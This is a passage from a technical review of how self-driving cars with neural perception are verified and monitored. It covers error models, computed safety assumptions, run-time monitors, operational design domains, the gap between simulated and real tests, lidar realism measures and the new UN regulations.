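Their theorem requires using the lowest confidence of any state as the figure for the whole system. In practice they recommend the median over all states, because a state with very little new data always has low confidence. The median could be misleading for a braking car. If the error rates are much worse within 20 metres but unchanged beyond that, most states still match, and the median stays high although the car has become dangerous. The check can also fail when the detector works better in the new place, because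 a miss rate of 2 percent is outside the old range too.

### Errors tied to a place

Some perception errors are not random once the car's position is fixed. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) studied the reflected lidar rays that had made the small racing car crash in the hallway. They trained a classifier on the recorded scans to predict, from the car's position and heading, which rays would fail to return, and set those rays to the maximum distance. A smooth generative model would have been unsuitable because it would also have to produce every distance between "wall at 1 metre" and "no wall". Waite and colleagues warn that such unrealistic noise makes verification much harder.

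With this model they verified a car that first cleans up its lidar data with another network. A table of average error rates could not have represented the problem. If reflections in one shop window in a hundred hide pedestrians from the detector, a city-wide table lists a miss rate of 1 percent for shop windows. But the detector misses the pedestrian at that window in every frame, each time the car drives past, and works perfectly at the other 99. Engineers can give that window its own row in the table only after they find it.

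## Finding and monitoring the assumptions that safety rests on

No one will ever list all of a city's oddities like that shop window, so engineers can also start from the car. They compute a condition A on the environment under which S always meets Φ, and the car checks while driving whether A still holds. The shop window doesn't have to appear in any model, because if its reflections make the perception software violate A and the car detects this in time, the car can slow down.

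### An assumption for the braking car

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, and Φ is simply "no collision". The camera takes 10 frames a second, the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after a frame, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². The controller brakes when the estimated distance d̂ is 30 metres or less. In the worst case, the car covers:

- 1.5 metres before the next frame
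- 3 metres during the delay
- 15²/12 = 18.75 metres while braking

That makes 23.25 metres. The car is safe if every frame taken from that distance or closer gives an estimate of 30 metres or less, so A can be

d̂ − d ≤ 30 − 23.25 = 6.75 metres

Perception may overestimate the distance by up to 6.75 metres. If the car also had to stay 5 metres clear of the obstacle, the limit would be 1.75 metres.

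This A is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because an overestimate of 20 metres does no harm when the obstacle is 100 metres away. If the car keeps braking once it has started, it needs only one estimate of 30 metres or less before the true distance drops below 21.75 metres. A is still useful because engineers can test it on single images, whereas testing the weaker condition requires whole approaches to an obstacle.

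Underestimates pass either test. Perception software that always reports 10 metres satisfies A, but the car makes no progress. Less extreme underestimates make it brake unnecessarily in moving traffic. To prevent this, engineers have to add a requirement to Φ, for example that the car must not brake for an obstacle more than 60 metres away. Limiting underestimates to 30 metres would guarantee that.

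### Introspective environment modelling

Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, gave this approach its name. "Introspective" means that engineers examine the system and its sensors in order to learn which environments it can cope with. Seshia wants a program to find the assumption, which should meet four demands:

1. It is sufficient, so the system meets Φ whenever A holds.
2. It is as weak as possible, so it rules out few environments in which the car would have been safe anyway.
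3. The car can check it with its own sensors, using little computing time and memory however long the drive lasts.
4. It fails well before Φ does, which leaves the car time to react.

If a person may have to take over, the car should also be able to explain which assumption has failed.

The approach still needs a model of the sensors that specifies which sequences of readings they could physically produce. Seshia considers this easier than modelling the environment because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments, but the deflected lidar pulses in the hallway show that it is still hard. The requirement Φ also has to change, because a car cannot check its distance from objects it has not detected. Seshia therefore restricts Φ to detected objects and to a short period. The restricted requirement is sound only if it implies the original one, which it does not when a cyclist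 is hidden behind a lorry.

In Seshia's main example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and passing five slower cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. It has a perfect lidar that covers the whole scene, and it needs 40 metres to stop. The resulting assumption is that the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next one at less than 0.5 m/s. The assumption doesn't restrict the other three, which are beyond the braking distance. The ego vehicle repeats the check every few milliseconds. An ordinary lane change of 3 metres in 4 seconds averages 0.75 m/s, so the second car would break the assumption by making one. The exact limits are doubtful, because Seshia allows 2 seconds for the stop, but steady braking from 20 m/s over 40 metres takes 4 seconds.

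Seshia worked out those limits by hand, but a program can find such limits, as in an example from his earlier work with Li, Sadigh and Sastry. The ego vehicle has to keep a leading car in view on a road divided into ten squares, while a third car may get in between. The program treats this as a game between the ego vehicle and the other two cars. If the other cars can force a failure, the program draws a graph of every way they can do so, then cuts the graph between the start and the failures. Each cut link is a move the other cars must not make, and A is the list of those moves. Engineers can require the cut to lie at least T steps before any failure, and can give each link a penalty for handing control to the driver unnecessarily. The program then picks the cut with the lowest total penalty.

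With T = 1, the program found three forbidden moves, all from the same arrangement of the cars. A larger T gives the driver more time, but the program must then forbid moves that might still have turned out well, so giving earlier warning conflicts with keeping the assumption weak. Seshia acknowledges that the method needs a road that can sensibly be divided into squares, and that the graph becomes too large for realistic problems.

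### Computing what perception must get right

Păsăreanu and colleagues compute A for the estimates that perception passes to the controller. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Combine the models of the controller and the vehicle's motion, add an error state for any violation of Φ, and let perception report anything at any time.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If the system can slip into it from some other state through steps that perception does not influence, count that state as an error too.
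3. Group the states that an observer cannot tell apart from the reports so far. If one state in a group is an error, count the whole group as an error.
4. Allow all sequences of reports that the system would never process, since they can do no harm.
5. Delete the error state. The sequences that remain are A.

In the toy car example with the parked van, three reports of "clear" starting from a gap of 3 lead to a crash, so the assumption A is that at least one of the first three reports is "obstacle". This is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, because every detector that meets it is safe and every one that can violate it can cause a crash.

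If the car may start at a gap of either 3 or 2 and the observer does not know which, the gap after one "clear" is 2 or 1, and another "clear" might cause a crash. The third step therefore counts the whole group as an error, and A becomes stricter, requiring an "obstacle" among the first two reports. A car that started at 3 would have been safe with a later "obstacle" report.

The case study was the taxiing aeroplane with the TaxiNet network, and Φ set the same limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees as before. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the heading into three ranges and the position into anything from 3 to 101. These are the results for an assumption about the estimates alone, computed on a laptop:

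| Possible reports | States of controller and plane | States in A | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

A stays small enough for an onboard computer to follow easily. The calculation doesn't use the network, so the network's size doesn't matter.

A second version of A, which also refers to the plane's true state, yields conditions for single images. For example, if the plane is on the right of the taxiway and pointing right, only a left turn keeps it safe. Three of the nine possible reports make the controller turn left, and two of those are wrong about the position or the heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues published error rates for the network in a model that treats position and heading errors as independent. By those rates, the network's report for this state is correct only 31 percent of the time, but it is one of the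 three safe reports 74 percent of the time. A test that counts every wrong report as unsafe would therefore make the network look much more dangerous than it is. Even so, unsafe reports 26 percent of the time would be far too many for an aeroplane without a monitor.

### What a monitor can observe

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a condition while the system operates and raises an alarm if the condition fails. Someone has to state the condition first, and researchers often neglect to do this for sensors. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time safety. They labelled each assumption by subject, and 8.5 percent of the labels concerned sensing or perception, while 54 percent concerned the mathematical model. Perception assumptions were less common for safety guarantees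 than for performance guarantees.

Even a clearly stated A can be impossible to check directly. The braking car would have to compare d̂ with the true distance d, and if it knew d it would not need the estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid this problem by monitoring the version of A that refers only to estimates. The plane starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. If the network's reports make it turn right, the next report must make it turn left; otherwise the monitor aborts the run. A model checker confirmed that the plane with this monitor never violates Φ.

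The monitor does not need the true state because the modelled plane starts in a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way, so the sequence of commands determines where it is. If a crosswind pushed a real plane sideways, the monitor would be tracking the wrong position.

The monitor also stops the plane often. Using error rates from 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as taxiing continues. This holds for both networks they analysed, but the probability rises much more slowly with the more accurate one.

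A car can check the camera's distance estimate against a second sensor. If a radar measures d to within half a metre, the monitor should raise an alarm once the camera's estimate exceeds the radar's by more than 6.25 metres. Without radar, the monitor can check whether successive camera estimates are consistent. At 15 m/s, the distance to a stationary obstacle should shrink by 1.5 metres per frame, so a sudden jump is suspicious. However, this check can't detect a constant overestimate of 10 metres, which still causes a crash.

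Missing data are easier to monitor than wrong data. Li and colleagues cite a safety proof that assumes at most k of any m successive measurements are missing. A monitor can check this by keeping a record of the last m time steps, because the car can detect when a measurement fails to arrive. But when the car's detector misses a pedestrian, the car cannot recognise the error, because the output looks the same as on an empty road.

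Another possibility is to monitor the causes of errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* trains a monitor that runs alongside the perception software and predicts when the software's output will be unreliable. The monitor takes inputs such as image blur and expresses the conditions in which perception is reliable as rules a person can read. It can learn that blurred images lead to missed pedestrians, but it can't learn that a particular shop window does unless its inputs distinguish that window.

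End-to-end networks may have no distance estimate or object list to monitor. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes writing the requirements in terms of the representations that the network has learned. If those representations contain no trace of a pedestrian, a monitor that reads them cannot raise an alarm about that pedestrian. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) instead recommends a system with explicit, meaningful states, so that monitors need not interpret neural activity. Explicit states make an alarm easier to understand, but engineers must design the driving system to provide them.

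### What the car does when the assumption fails

Once A fails, the proof no longer covers the car, although a crash may still be avoidable. Seshia suggests a degraded mode, in which the system meets a weaker requirement. The braking car can also keep its requirement and change how it drives. If overestimates may reach 12 metres at dusk, it can start braking at an estimated 36 metres instead of 30, or keep the 30-metre threshold and slow to 13 m/s. Either change makes the car safe under this weaker assumption.

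A human driver needs far more warning. If taking over requires 5 seconds, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 75 metres in that time. An alarm 22 metres from the obstacle comes too late for the driver, so the car has to brake immediately on its own.

Stopping is not always safe. In the TaxiNet model, an abort ends the run, which is reasonable for a plane that can wait on the taxiway, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving car whose monitors trigger a backup system, ideally before an assumption fails. The backup meets a smaller set of safety requirements and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The fallback manoeuvres in Pek and Althoff's BMW are a working example. A backup has to be independent of whatever caused the alarm, because if both systems use the same camera,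 low sun can disable both.

### The operational design domain

Engineers already write down one large set of assumptions, the operational design domain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) cites two standards for specifying it, the international ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883. According to *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023), its purpose in self-driving cars is to ensure safe operation within the stated conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state.

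The domain and A describe different things. People write the domain in terms of roads, weather and speed, while a program can derive A in terms of estimates and commands. The domain also determines how strict A has to be, as the braking car shows if a wet road reduces its braking to 4 m/s²:

| Road and speed | Distance needed | Largest overestimate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, 15 m/s | 23.25 m | 6.75 m |
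| Wet, 15 m/s | 32.6 m | None |
| Wet, 12 m/s | 21.6 m | 8.4 m |

On the wet road at 15 m/s, the car can hit the obstacle even if every estimate is exact. The domain therefore has to exclude wet roads or set a lower speed limit for them.

A car can check for rain or darkness much more easily than for a perception error, but monitoring the domain alone is enough only if A holds throughout it. In the VerifAI experiment, the network would still have missed the traffic cones with the orange car behind them on a dry road in full daylight. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution* points out that the domain of a system with learned components may be hard to determine precisely in advance.

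Engineers can narrow the domain to exclude conditions under which tests show that A often fails. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* relies on an expert to name the relevant conditions, such as bright and dark light, and supply data for each. For the taxiing plane, excluding darkness would remove most of the risk. Excluding it for a car requires predicting when it will occur, which is easy for sunset but requires a map that marks unlit tunnels.

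### Proofs for AI in general

Dalrymple and colleagues want to prove AI systems in general safe against a model of the world, which should over-approximate all relevant effects where feasible. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physical and social environments are too complex to model well enough. Dickson's test case is self-driving cars, which have no formal guarantee against crashing despite heavy investment. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, it may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a monitor can switch to a cautious backup if the data contradict the model. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a guarantee can account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε per step, a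 proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and ten steps a second, this lower bound falls to 55 percent after a minute. Models need not be exact, but traffic is still difficult to handle this way, because a model that allows everything makes it impossible to prove ordinary driving safe, and a monitor detects only what reaches the sensors. In November 2025 ARIA (2025), the British research agency that funded a programme based on the idea, explained why it was changing course. The programme now concentrates on mathematical tools and cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

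*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* makes a narrower case for cars. It proposes combining verified software, measured failure rates for sensors and the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, so that the car would not cause accidents as long as the assumptions hold. The author added the bracketed words to the title after Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objected that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because the car would need perfect knowledge of its own ignorance. Dietterich suggested stating the assumptions explicitly and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink them. Shrinking them can involve trade-offs. If the braking car started to brake at an estimated 34 metres instead of 30, it could tolerate an overestimate of 10.75 metres, but it would also brake unnecessarily more often.

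## Testing the environment model against real driving

To find out how far they can trust an environment model and its assumptions, engineers have to run the same situation both in the model and with a real car, and compare the results. *Comprehensive Assessment of LiDAR Evaluation Metrics* (Ali, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an automated driving system would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that it is 20 percent safer than the average human driver, measured by fatalities. Most testing therefore takes place in simulation, and engineers have to judge from a small number of real runs whether the simulation is accurate enough.

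### False confidence and false alarms

Each pair of runs has one of four outcomes:

| | Real car fails | Real car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car fails | Failure found | False alarm |
| Simulated car passes | False confidence | Pass confirmed |

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call the two ways a simulation can mislead engineers false confidence and false alarms. False confidence arises when the simulated world is easier than the real one, so the car passes tests that it would fail on the road. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not recur in reality, and engineers may spend weeks looking for a defect in the car when the defect is in the simulator. In the toy system with the parked van, leaving out the misses at dusk would cause false confidence, and allowing a miss at a gap of 1 would cause false alarms.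 With a real car, engineers can count such errors instead of deducing them from the model.

False confidence is more dangerous, since nobody investigates a test that the car has passed. Engineers therefore need to know the two error rates separately. A comparison of averages, such as the performance gap that Aljalbout and colleagues use, can hide both. Suppose a car fails 10 of 100 scenarios in simulation and 10 on the road, with no scenario failed in both. The gap is zero, although 20 of the 100 simulated verdicts are wrong.

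### What engineers can compare

A yes-or-no verdict does not show where a simulation went wrong, so engineers also compare earlier stages, from the sensor data to the planned path.

| Stage | Typical measure | What good agreement can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Distance between two point clouds | A network that reacts strongly to a small difference |
| Detections | Share of road users detected in both versions | A mismatch on the one road user that affects the plan |
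| Planned paths | Distance between the two paths | Differences that grow once the car follows its plan |
| Test verdicts | Pass or fail | Errors that happen to cancel out |

For the braking car from the previous section, a small difference between the simulated and real cameras can change the verdict. At 15 m/s, the car is safe as long as it never overestimates the distance to the obstacle by more than 6.75 metres. If the simulated camera leads to an overestimate of 6.5 metres and the real one to 7, the two agree to within half a metre, but only the simulated car is sure to stop in time.

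Agreement on the verdict does not show that the earlier stages are right either. Suppose the real camera overestimates distance by up to 6.5 metres, and the real car passes with 25 centimetres to spare. The simulated camera is too accurate, with overestimates of only 2.5 metres, but the simulated brakes are too weak, slowing the car at 5 m/s² instead of 6. The simulated car then needs 27 metres to stop, which leaves room for an overestimate of 3 metres, so it also passes, with 50 centimetres to spare. If an engineer corrects the brakes but not the camera, the simulated margin grows to 4.25 metres, which is much too optimistic compared with the real 25 centimetres.

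Recorded drives are enough for comparing the model's sensor data and detections with real ones. Checking the verification verdict requires running a real car through the scenario, because the verdict depends on the closed loop, in which the car's actions affect what it senses next.

### Twenty-three runs on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes such an experiment. The researchers scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and rebuilt it in the LGSVL simulator. They ran the open-source driving software Apollo 3.5 both in the simulator and in a Lincoln MKZ with a 128-laser lidar. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. Φ required the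 centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so this leaves little room in front.

The researchers simulated 1,294 cases, of which about 2 percent were unsafe. They chose seven to repeat on the track: two unsafe cases, three "marginal" cases that were safe but had settings similar to those of unsafe cases, and two safe cases for which the cases with similar settings were also safe. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The table gives the smallest distance in metres between the two centres.

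| Case | In simulation | In each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

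Of the 8 runs that failed in simulation, 5 also failed in real driving (62.5 percent), and 14 of the 15 that passed in simulation also passed (93.3 percent). The simulation therefore gave three false alarms and missed one failure. In one of the five repeated failures, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy stood still, and hit it.

The simulator was clearly of some use in choosing tests. If its results were unrelated to what happened on the track, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred experiments. But the percentages are very uncertain. Standard 95 percent confidence intervals are 24 to 91 percent for the failures and 68 to 99.8 percent for the passes, and even these are too narrow, because they treat the 23 runs as independent when they were repeated runs of seven cases.

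The first unsafe case was unsafe in two track runs and safe in two others, so the simulator's classification of it was neither right nor wrong. The simulator should have predicted a probability. Some of the variation came from the equipment, since a team member had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. The exact limit also affects the results, since one of the five failures missed it by 6 centimetres and would have passed with a limit of 2.4 metres.

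The case of false confidence was more serious. The simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real one came within 1.94 metres, which the researchers call a very near miss.

### Why the two versions differed

The researchers measured the dummy's actual timing in recorded track runs and re-simulated each run five times with that timing, to separate the simulator's errors from those of the track equipment. They compared the car's movements in four of these runs using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest deviation between two drives, in metres or seconds, and accounts for shifts in time. The track and the simulator differed by 5 to 11 on average, and the five simulations of a run differed from one another by 1 to 4. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation between simulations came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

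If engineers knew an upper limit for this deviation, they could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the track. Leaving timing aside, if the real car can be up to 5 metres from the simulated car's position, the simulated car must stay at least 7.5 metres from the pedestrian to guarantee that the real one stays at least 2.5 metres away. None of the seven cases meets that condition, not even the two safe ones. The researchers conclude that their simulator was good enough to produce similar runs but not to support guarantees. One visible error was that the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not reproduce the effect of a slight uphill slope.

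They also replayed the recordings of the six unsafe track runs to look for causes. In four, the planner switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In one, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk round the car. In the last, the only run with a perception failure and the only one with a collision, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A simulation with perfect sensors might have exposed the planning faults but would have missed the cause of the crash. The diagnosis covers only the track runs, so a failure that occurred both in simulation and on the track may have had a different cause in each.

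### How many real runs are enough

Even a low rate of false confidence can hide most of the failures, because most simulated runs are safe. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. If five-eighths of those and 2 percent of the other 1,268 are unsafe in reality, the simulator has found 16 real failures and missed 25. The track experiment cannot rule this out, because five runs of the two safe cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent.

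Engineers need about 300 real runs without a failure, on cases picked at random from the simulated passes, to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of those passes would fail on the track. At GoMentum, eight people took half a day to set up a scenario with one pedestrian at one intersection, and another half day to do about 25 runs. At that pace, 300 runs of that one scenario would take six days, plus the set-up.

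Engineers can reduce the number of real runs by combining them with simulated ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to Sim2Val, a method that uses control variates, a standard technique in statistics. Engineers simulate a large number of scenarios and also drive a few of them, picked at random, with the real car. They then estimate the real failure rate as

R − β (S_few − S_all)

Here R is the failure rate in the real runs, S_few is the simulated failure rate in those scenarios, and S_all is the simulated failure rate in all scenarios. If the scenarios driven for real are harder than average, S_few is higher than S_all, and the formula lowers the estimate. The factor β sets the size of the correction. A simulator that is too easy everywhere has little effect on the estimate, because the error affects S_few and S_all alike.

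The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and real verdicts. With the best β and plenty of simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. In the 23 track runs ρ is about 0.6, so engineers would need roughly 37 percent fewer real runs for the same precision. The correlation might differ for randomly chosen scenarios, because the researchers deliberately picked cases that were clearly safe, clearly unsafe or close to the boundary.

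### When simulators disagree

A second simulator costs much less than a test track. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives an example in which the same lane-keeping software drives the same road in three simulators. The car reaches the end of the road in all three, but it fails the test on the way in Donkey and BeamNG and passes in Udacity, so at least one of the verdicts must be wrong about a real car. Possible reasons for the disagreement include random variation in the simulators, bugs, and poor synchronisation between a simulator and the test program.

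*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Three scores measured how close each run came to a failure. One score was very similar in both simulators and another was similar apart from a few outliers, but the third often differed. The researchers suspect the third score differed because it depended on sensors, which the two simulators model differently. They did not test this explanation by repeating the search without that score, but it is consistent with the lidar results, where details such as beam spacing differed between a simulator's default and the real device.

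The paper argues that a result which does not carry over to another simulator is unlikely to carry over to the road. The warning is reasonable, but agreement between simulators is much weaker evidence than agreement with a real car. If both simulators use simple ray casting, neither reproduces the deflected pulses that made the small racing car crash in the hallway, and the car will pass in both.

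### Two measures of lidar realism

Engineers would also like to judge a simulated lidar by its data alone, before they test any driving software. Ali and colleagues propose that a good measure of the difference between two scans should be zero when the scans are identical, give the same value whichever scan comes first, respond to every kind of change, be quick to compute and have a fixed range. They tried several measures on scans altered by, for instance, rotating the sensor, changing the number of lasers, or adding noise and stray points. The density-aware Chamfer distance did best.

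The ordinary Chamfer distance averages the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other scan. It detects differences in density poorly. Suppose a real lidar returns 10 points from a pedestrian and a simulated lidar returns 40, in tight groups of four around the real points. Every point has a close neighbour, so the distance is almost zero. The density-aware version gives each simulated point only a quarter of the credit for matching the real point its group shares, and the result is about 0.38 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

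Ali and colleagues then scanned a controlled area that contained only stationary objects, built a virtual copy of it and simulated the lidar from the same positions. The average distance between real and simulated scans was 0.63. They call this a slight difference in geometry, which is hard to accept for a value past the middle of the scale. They also ran both scans through a neural network that labels each part of a scan, for example as road or building, and the two sets of labels overlapped by only 21 percent on average. The density-aware distance still correlated most strongly with the network's results of all the measures tested, which makes it the best guide of these to perception, but not to braking. Because nothing in the scene moved, the test could not include motion blur, which strongly affected driving decisions in the highway study.

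The point-density check by Degenstein and colleagues is simpler, but it doesn't measure where the points fall on the object. Twenty points on a pedestrian's hat therefore count as much as 20 spread from head to foot.

One of their results shows how this can mislead. Besides lidars with the even and the true beam spacing, they simulated one with all 104 lasers in a band of about 10 degrees near the horizon. If such a sensor is 2 metres above the ground, its lowest beam is 1.4 metres up at a distance of 5 metres, so it would pass over a small child. Yet for the pedestrian, this lidar scored 0.558, almost the same as the 0.559 for the lidar with the true spacing. The score gives every metre of distance the same weight, which probably explains why the gap close to the car made so little difference.

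The score also leaves out distances at which the real lidar returned no points, because the calculation would divide by zero. If the simulated lidar still detects a pedestrian at those distances, the score does not fall, even though this kind of error produces false confidence. Degenstein and colleagues present the method as an early check for gross mistakes. They set no pass mark and leave the link between the score and detection to future work.

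### What researchers have measured so far

In a survey published in October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real tests. Of these, 56 only measure the difference and 179 try to reduce it. Of the 179, 103 don't also measure the difference, and 15 of those 103 contain no real evaluation of whether the attempt worked.

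The survey sorts the main measurements into four families: sensor data or perception (107 studies), driving behaviour (96), vehicle dynamics (37), and safety outcomes such as collisions (34). Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, nine from at least three, and three from all four. Most studies therefore cannot show whether a difference in sensor data has any effect on safety. Even the 61 may not show it, because a study can report image quality and collision rates without testing whether one affects the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine from their data how many studies test for such effects.

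These studies also use real cars less often than their subject suggests. In 50 of them, researchers ran physical tests with a vehicle or other hardware, and the reference for comparison had a real scene, real sensing and real control. Others use recorded data, partly simulated references or no reference at all. In 188 studies, or 80 percent, the researchers report no public code, data or other material, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison with a different simulator or a newer driving system.

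These numbers cover only published research, because the survey includes English-language, peer-reviewed work since 2018 and excludes industrial reports. A company with a large fleet could have thousands of unpublished pairs of matching real and simulated drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of such pairs, including cases close to the boundary between pass and fail, with all four outcomes reported.

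### What regulators ask for

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations agreed on two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 extends common requirements to countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice of 30 July.

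Manufacturers need a safety management system that passes an audit, and they must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet what UN News (2026) calls "strict credibility criteria". They must also combine virtual tests with track and real-road tests. A proposal of 10 June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. A manufacturer would then have to state, for example, that a simulator does not model deep water.

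In the assessment framework that Ali and colleagues describe, credibility depends not only on accuracy but also on whether the software is correct, usable and suited to the purpose, how experienced the team is and where the data come from. Earlier UN guidelines, as Lambertenghi and colleagues summarise them, recommend comparing virtual with physical tests and justifying any conclusion about scenarios outside that comparison. An earlier UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, available on EUR-Lex, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual tools.

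A new standard, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for this assessment. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it covers how well a virtual test environment performs, how its developers built it, and how engineers use it. Use matters because even an accurate simulator gives misleading results outside the conditions in which it was checked. Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, who also worked on the lidar study with Ali and colleagues, led the project with Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick. Manufacturers can use the standard to support an application under Regulation 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

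The manufacturer assembles the evidence. Under Regulation 185, an approval authority or a technical service (a testing organisation that the authority appoints) judges it. Some requirements in the regulation have no matching instructions for assessment, according to a British paper from September 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A guidance document should help, but the forum will not vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

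### No pass mark for a simulated sensor

Public descriptions of the two regulations and the ISO standard give no numerical threshold for sensor fidelity, such as a minimum level of agreement between detections from real and simulated lidar. This fits the general approach that Japan's representative described to the forum in March 2026, in which the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case (the manufacturer's reasoned argument that the car is safe) and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

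There are good reasons not to set one threshold for every vehicle. In the highway study, even the best simulated lidar was less accurate at long range, which could be good enough for a slow shuttle bus but far too poor for a lorry on a motorway. The lidar that misses small children nearby also had almost the same point-density score as the one with the true beam spacing, so a threshold on that score would hardly have distinguished them.

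Without a common threshold, however, each manufacturer has to propose its own criteria, and two authorities may judge the same evidence differently. A limit on false confidence would be more useful than a limit on sensor error because it relates directly to the decision. It would have to apply to a stated class of scenarios, such as pedestrians crossing in daylight at up to 30 mph, and manufacturers would have to choose the real test runs without knowing their results. A low limit would require many runs, as the calculation for GoMentum shows. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest leaving a verdict open when a plausible simulator error could reverse it, and giving those cases priority for track testing.

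According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, permits idealised perception in its virtual tests, so a simulation can pass without a sensor model. A good result in these tests is therefore not evidence that the car would detect an obstacle.

Evidence from paired runs also goes out of date. It applies to one version of the driving software, the sensors and the simulator, and an update to any of them can change how well the simulated and real runs agree. Repeating every track test after each update would be impractical, so Lambertenghi and colleagues want methods that identify which comparisons an update affects. The UN groups have listed the rules on credibility and testing for their next phase of work, and Japan has asked them to consider end-to-end systems as well. These systems provide no detections to compare, so engineers may have to rely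 on the planned paths and on whether the real car passes the test.
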